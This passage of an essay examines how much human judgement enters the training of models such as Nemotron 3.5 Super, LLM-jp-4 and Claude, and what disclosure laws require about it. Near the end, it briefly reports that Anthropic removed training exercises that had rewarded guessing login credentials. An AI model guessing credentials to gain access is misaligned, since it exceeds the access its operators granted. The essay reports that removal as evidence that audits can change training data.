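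NVIDIA also worked with data vendors on questions that take 50 to 100 searches to answer, and used professional tasks from the company AfterQuery. The people who build such tasks decide what the model practises and often what counts as success. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) measures the effect of training the later Super model separately on five sets of tasks that experts had built for Surge AI. The software tasks raised its score on a coding test from 86.9% to 92.1%. On a test of office automation, the model before this training never opened the inbox or the messaging app Slack in 74.3% of tasks, and often acted without the information it needed. Training on the tool-use tasks cut that share to 41.2%. In the ledger, this counts as delegated judgement, because a few experts' knowledge of how to approach a job is applied automatically to every attempt.

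### Nemotron 3.5 Super and reused ratings

For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA trained an "alignment teacher", a copy of the model that specialises in pleasing people in conversation. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* states that the teacher's training included "newly collected preference data". The description doesn't specify how many ratings were collected, who made them or what instructions the raters followed.

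Those ratings influenced the final model indirectly. The pipeline trained the teacher using preference data and a new version of Ultra's reward model, which compared each of the teacher's answers with one from Google's Gemma 4. The teacher and others for different skills then scored the final model's own answers token by token.

According to the report, the first stage of this final training ran for 30 steps of 512 prompts, with 20% going to the alignment teacher. The second ran for 40 steps of 1,024 prompts, with 30% going to that teacher. The teacher therefore graded about 15,360 of 56,320 answers, or 27%. People graded none of the answers, so the share of human judgement in this final training is 0% if only direct judgement counts and at least 27% if inherited judgement also counts.

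People also reviewed samples of the synthetic text that NVIDIA made in 22 Indian languages, most of it for future use rather than for Super's pretraining. The collection holds about 2.83 trillion tokens, and one person reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need about 18,000 years to read it all. For the twelve main languages, a model translated the documents, scored its own translations from 0 to 100 and kept those that reached 75. NVIDIA acknowledges that the scores may be biased towards the model's own translations. The company used the reviewers' comments to improve the instructions and checks, so one reviewer who noticed a recurring mistranslation could improve millions of documents.

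Other models have reused NVIDIA's ratings instead of adding new ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) took its RLHF dataset from the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano. The dataset contains the HelpSteer3 ratings, part of a collection of votes by LMArena users and some synthetic safety data. The HelpSteer3 raters and the LMArena voters judged answers from older models, so none of them judged Cascade 2's own answers. A tally that recorded only whether a model was trained on human preferences would count this the same as a new round of ratings.

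### LLM-jp-4

LLM-jp-4's preference training used no human comparisons. Its judge, gpt-oss-120b, followed one set of instructions for helpfulness and another for safety in judging almost 300,000 preference pairs across the two versions of the model. The helpfulness criteria were usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. Someone chose to include depth but not brevity, and that choice probably influenced the model more than any individual rating could.

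People contributed much more to the SFT data, but gpt-oss-120b rewrote most of what they had written. One source, ichikara-instruction, consists of Japanese questions and answers that people wrote by hand. Liu and colleagues kept the questions and had gpt-oss-120b write new answers. Only the questions still count as human work, although a summary might list the whole source as "manually created".

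The researchers kept the original human answers to 1,462 safety prompts and had the model add only the reasoning. They also made 249 question-and-answer pairs about LLM-jp. Professional annotators wrote the questions, volunteers from the project answered them, and the researchers selected and lightly revised the pairs before translating them into English.

Without repeats, these two sets would have made up less than 0.02% of the SFT text. The researchers repeated the safety examples 16 times and the questions about LLM-jp five times, which raised their share to about 0.2% without anyone writing new answers. A count of examples is therefore ambiguous unless readers know whether it includes repeats.

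The 2,243 hand-written mathematics problems have a wider influence, because variations on them make up about 6% of the SFT text. If none of the hand-written problems had covered probability, the model would have had no probability problems to vary.

The human judgement that a pipeline inherits from other models can't be fully counted. Part of what gpt-oss-120b learned about helpful answers came from OpenAI's own training, and Liu and colleagues can name that model but can't count the people who contributed to its training. The same is true of Nemotron 3.5 Super, whose training examples came partly from Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen and Gemma models.

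### How seven experts changed a model

A very small share of human judgement can have a large effect if people choose carefully where to use it. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes about a year of work to create data for aligning a model with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Seven scholars and doctoral candidates asked questions and read three models' answers side by side. They kept a question only if at least one answer was unacceptable, then supplied a better answer.

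This produced 2,782 answers, about eight per expert per working week. The researchers added these answers to roughly 2.94 million other SFT examples, so the experts' work made up less than 0.1% of the total. They trained one small model with the experts' answers and one without. Three senior scholars then compared the two models' answers to 150 new questions, without knowing which model had written which answer. They preferred the model trained with the experts' answers in 51.3% of judgements and the other in 14.4%. The rest were ties or cases where both answers failed.

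The experts' rejections of model answers also yielded 5,386 preference pairs, almost 3% of the preference data. Adding these pairs helped much less than adding the experts' answers. The scholars preferred the model with both additions in 28.0% of judgements and the model with only the answers added in 20.9%, a gap that could be due to chance. If influence depended on share of the data, the pairs would have mattered about 30 times as much as the answers.

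The same three scholars had led the data teams, helped define the framework and written the test questions, so the result shows that the model learned what they wanted rather than what Muslims in general would prefer. The test questions also covered much the same subjects as the training data. The model had only about 4 billion parameters, so a larger one might already have handled some of these questions well.

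For 543 of the 2,782 answers (19.5%), an expert had adopted a model's answer word for word. These answers are synthetic if classified by who wrote them, but human if classified by who decided to use them, because an expert read each one and could have rejected it. Classifying by decision is better for judging control over the data.

### Careful rules or hurried ratings

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, is the classic case of delegated judgement. Anthropic trained the reward model on harm comparisons labelled by an AI model using sixteen written principles, and on helpfulness comparisons labelled by people.

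There is a good argument that such rules give people more control than ratings do. Suppose a company can pay for 400 hours of work. It could collect 12,000 ratings at two minutes each, or have a small group spend 25 hours on each of sixteen principles, debating the wording and testing it on difficult cases. Outsiders can read the principles and object to them. The ratings also contain a policy, but nobody has written it down, and the raters may not know what it is. If the model turns out preachy, the group can reword a principle and run the process again, while a company that relies on ratings may have to collect many of them again.

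Ratings also depend on rules more than they seem to. Raters follow the company's guidelines, and a tired rater with two minutes may do little more than apply them. In that case, the ratings are partly the company's judgement, delegated to a person instead of a machine.

One argument against relying on rules is that people interpret them differently. The three scholars who worked with Sencar and colleagues had shaped the framework themselves, yet when they judged the same pairs of answers, their agreement was only 0.142 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. All three preferred the models trained on the experts' data overall, but they disagreed about particular answers. Some disagreement is natural when both answers are decent. But if people who shaped a framework read the same answers so differently, its text must leave a great deal open to interpretation, and a model applying it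 will fill those gaps with what it learned elsewhere.

Mistakes in rules also spread differently from raters' mistakes. If raters choose correctly 75% of the time and their errors are random, a reward model with enough ratings can still learn the right preference. If one of sixteen principles is wrong and each label uses a principle drawn at random, about 6% of the labels follow the wrong principle, and more labels of the same kind won't cancel the error. A rule also covers only what its writers foresaw, whereas a rater can dislike a strange answer for a reason nobody thought to write down.

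Human control therefore depends less on whether people write rules or give ratings than on whether they see the results and can act on them. People who write a principle but never read the labels it produces have weak control, even if the principle is well written. In these examples, people have the most control when they write a rule, read what a machine does with it, and revise the rule. NVIDIA did this with the chat model for Ultra, and Anthropic did it when it reworded its principles.

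Anthropic's newer approach makes human judgement harder to count. In January 2026 it published a long constitution for Claude, which mostly explains values and reasons and contains only a few absolute prohibitions. The company says Claude uses it to create several kinds of training data, including conversations where the constitution is relevant, answers that fit it and rankings of possible answers. In the 2022 system, each comparison drew on one principle, so a log could record which principle had produced each label. A ranking based on the whole document leaves no such record. The company would have to change a paragraph, generate the data again and compare the results to find out how that paragraph affects the data.

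### What outsiders can find out

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used to train, test and fine-tune their systems. They must state whether they used synthetic data, and may explain why. They must also describe the types of labels in labelled datasets, but they don't have to disclose who applied the labels, how many people worked on them or how often those people agreed. They may give the number of data points as a general range.

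The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template, companies state whether they made synthetic data for training, what kind it was and which models generated it. They can give the amount of data in broad ranges. The template doesn't require the number of human ratings, the rules that LLM judges applied, the share of material that filters removed or the results of any human audit.

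Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 fills in little of the ledger. For two or three of the six lines, the kinds of data it lists partly show who decided. But it doesn't give the number of decisions, so a reader can't tell whether people compared a thousand answers or a million.

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, mostly cover the finished model's abilities and risks. But they sometimes include details that neither law requires, such as Anthropic's removal of training exercises that had rewarded guessing login credentials. This is rare public evidence that an audit changed the data. Anthropic chose to report it, however, so if another card mentions no such change, the data may have had no fault, the company may not have audited it, or it may not have disclosed the result.

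NVIDIA and the LLM-jp researchers publish far more than either law demands, and their ledgers still have gaps. Companies have a commercial reason to leave them, because ratings are expensive and a competitor could learn from the details. They could give away much less and still answer five questions:

1. How many examples did people write or rate for this model, and how many ratings did it take from earlier projects?
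2. Which models judged the rest, and what were those models trained on?
3. Who wrote the rules for judging, and are the rules public?
4. How much material did the filters discard, and who set the cut-offs?
5. How many finished examples did people read, how many were faulty, and what did the company change as a result?

The second question is the hardest to answer fully. A reader can use the EU template to trace a model's data to the model that generated it, and perhaps find that model's own summary. But if none of the summaries includes the number of raters, following the chain back will only identify more models.
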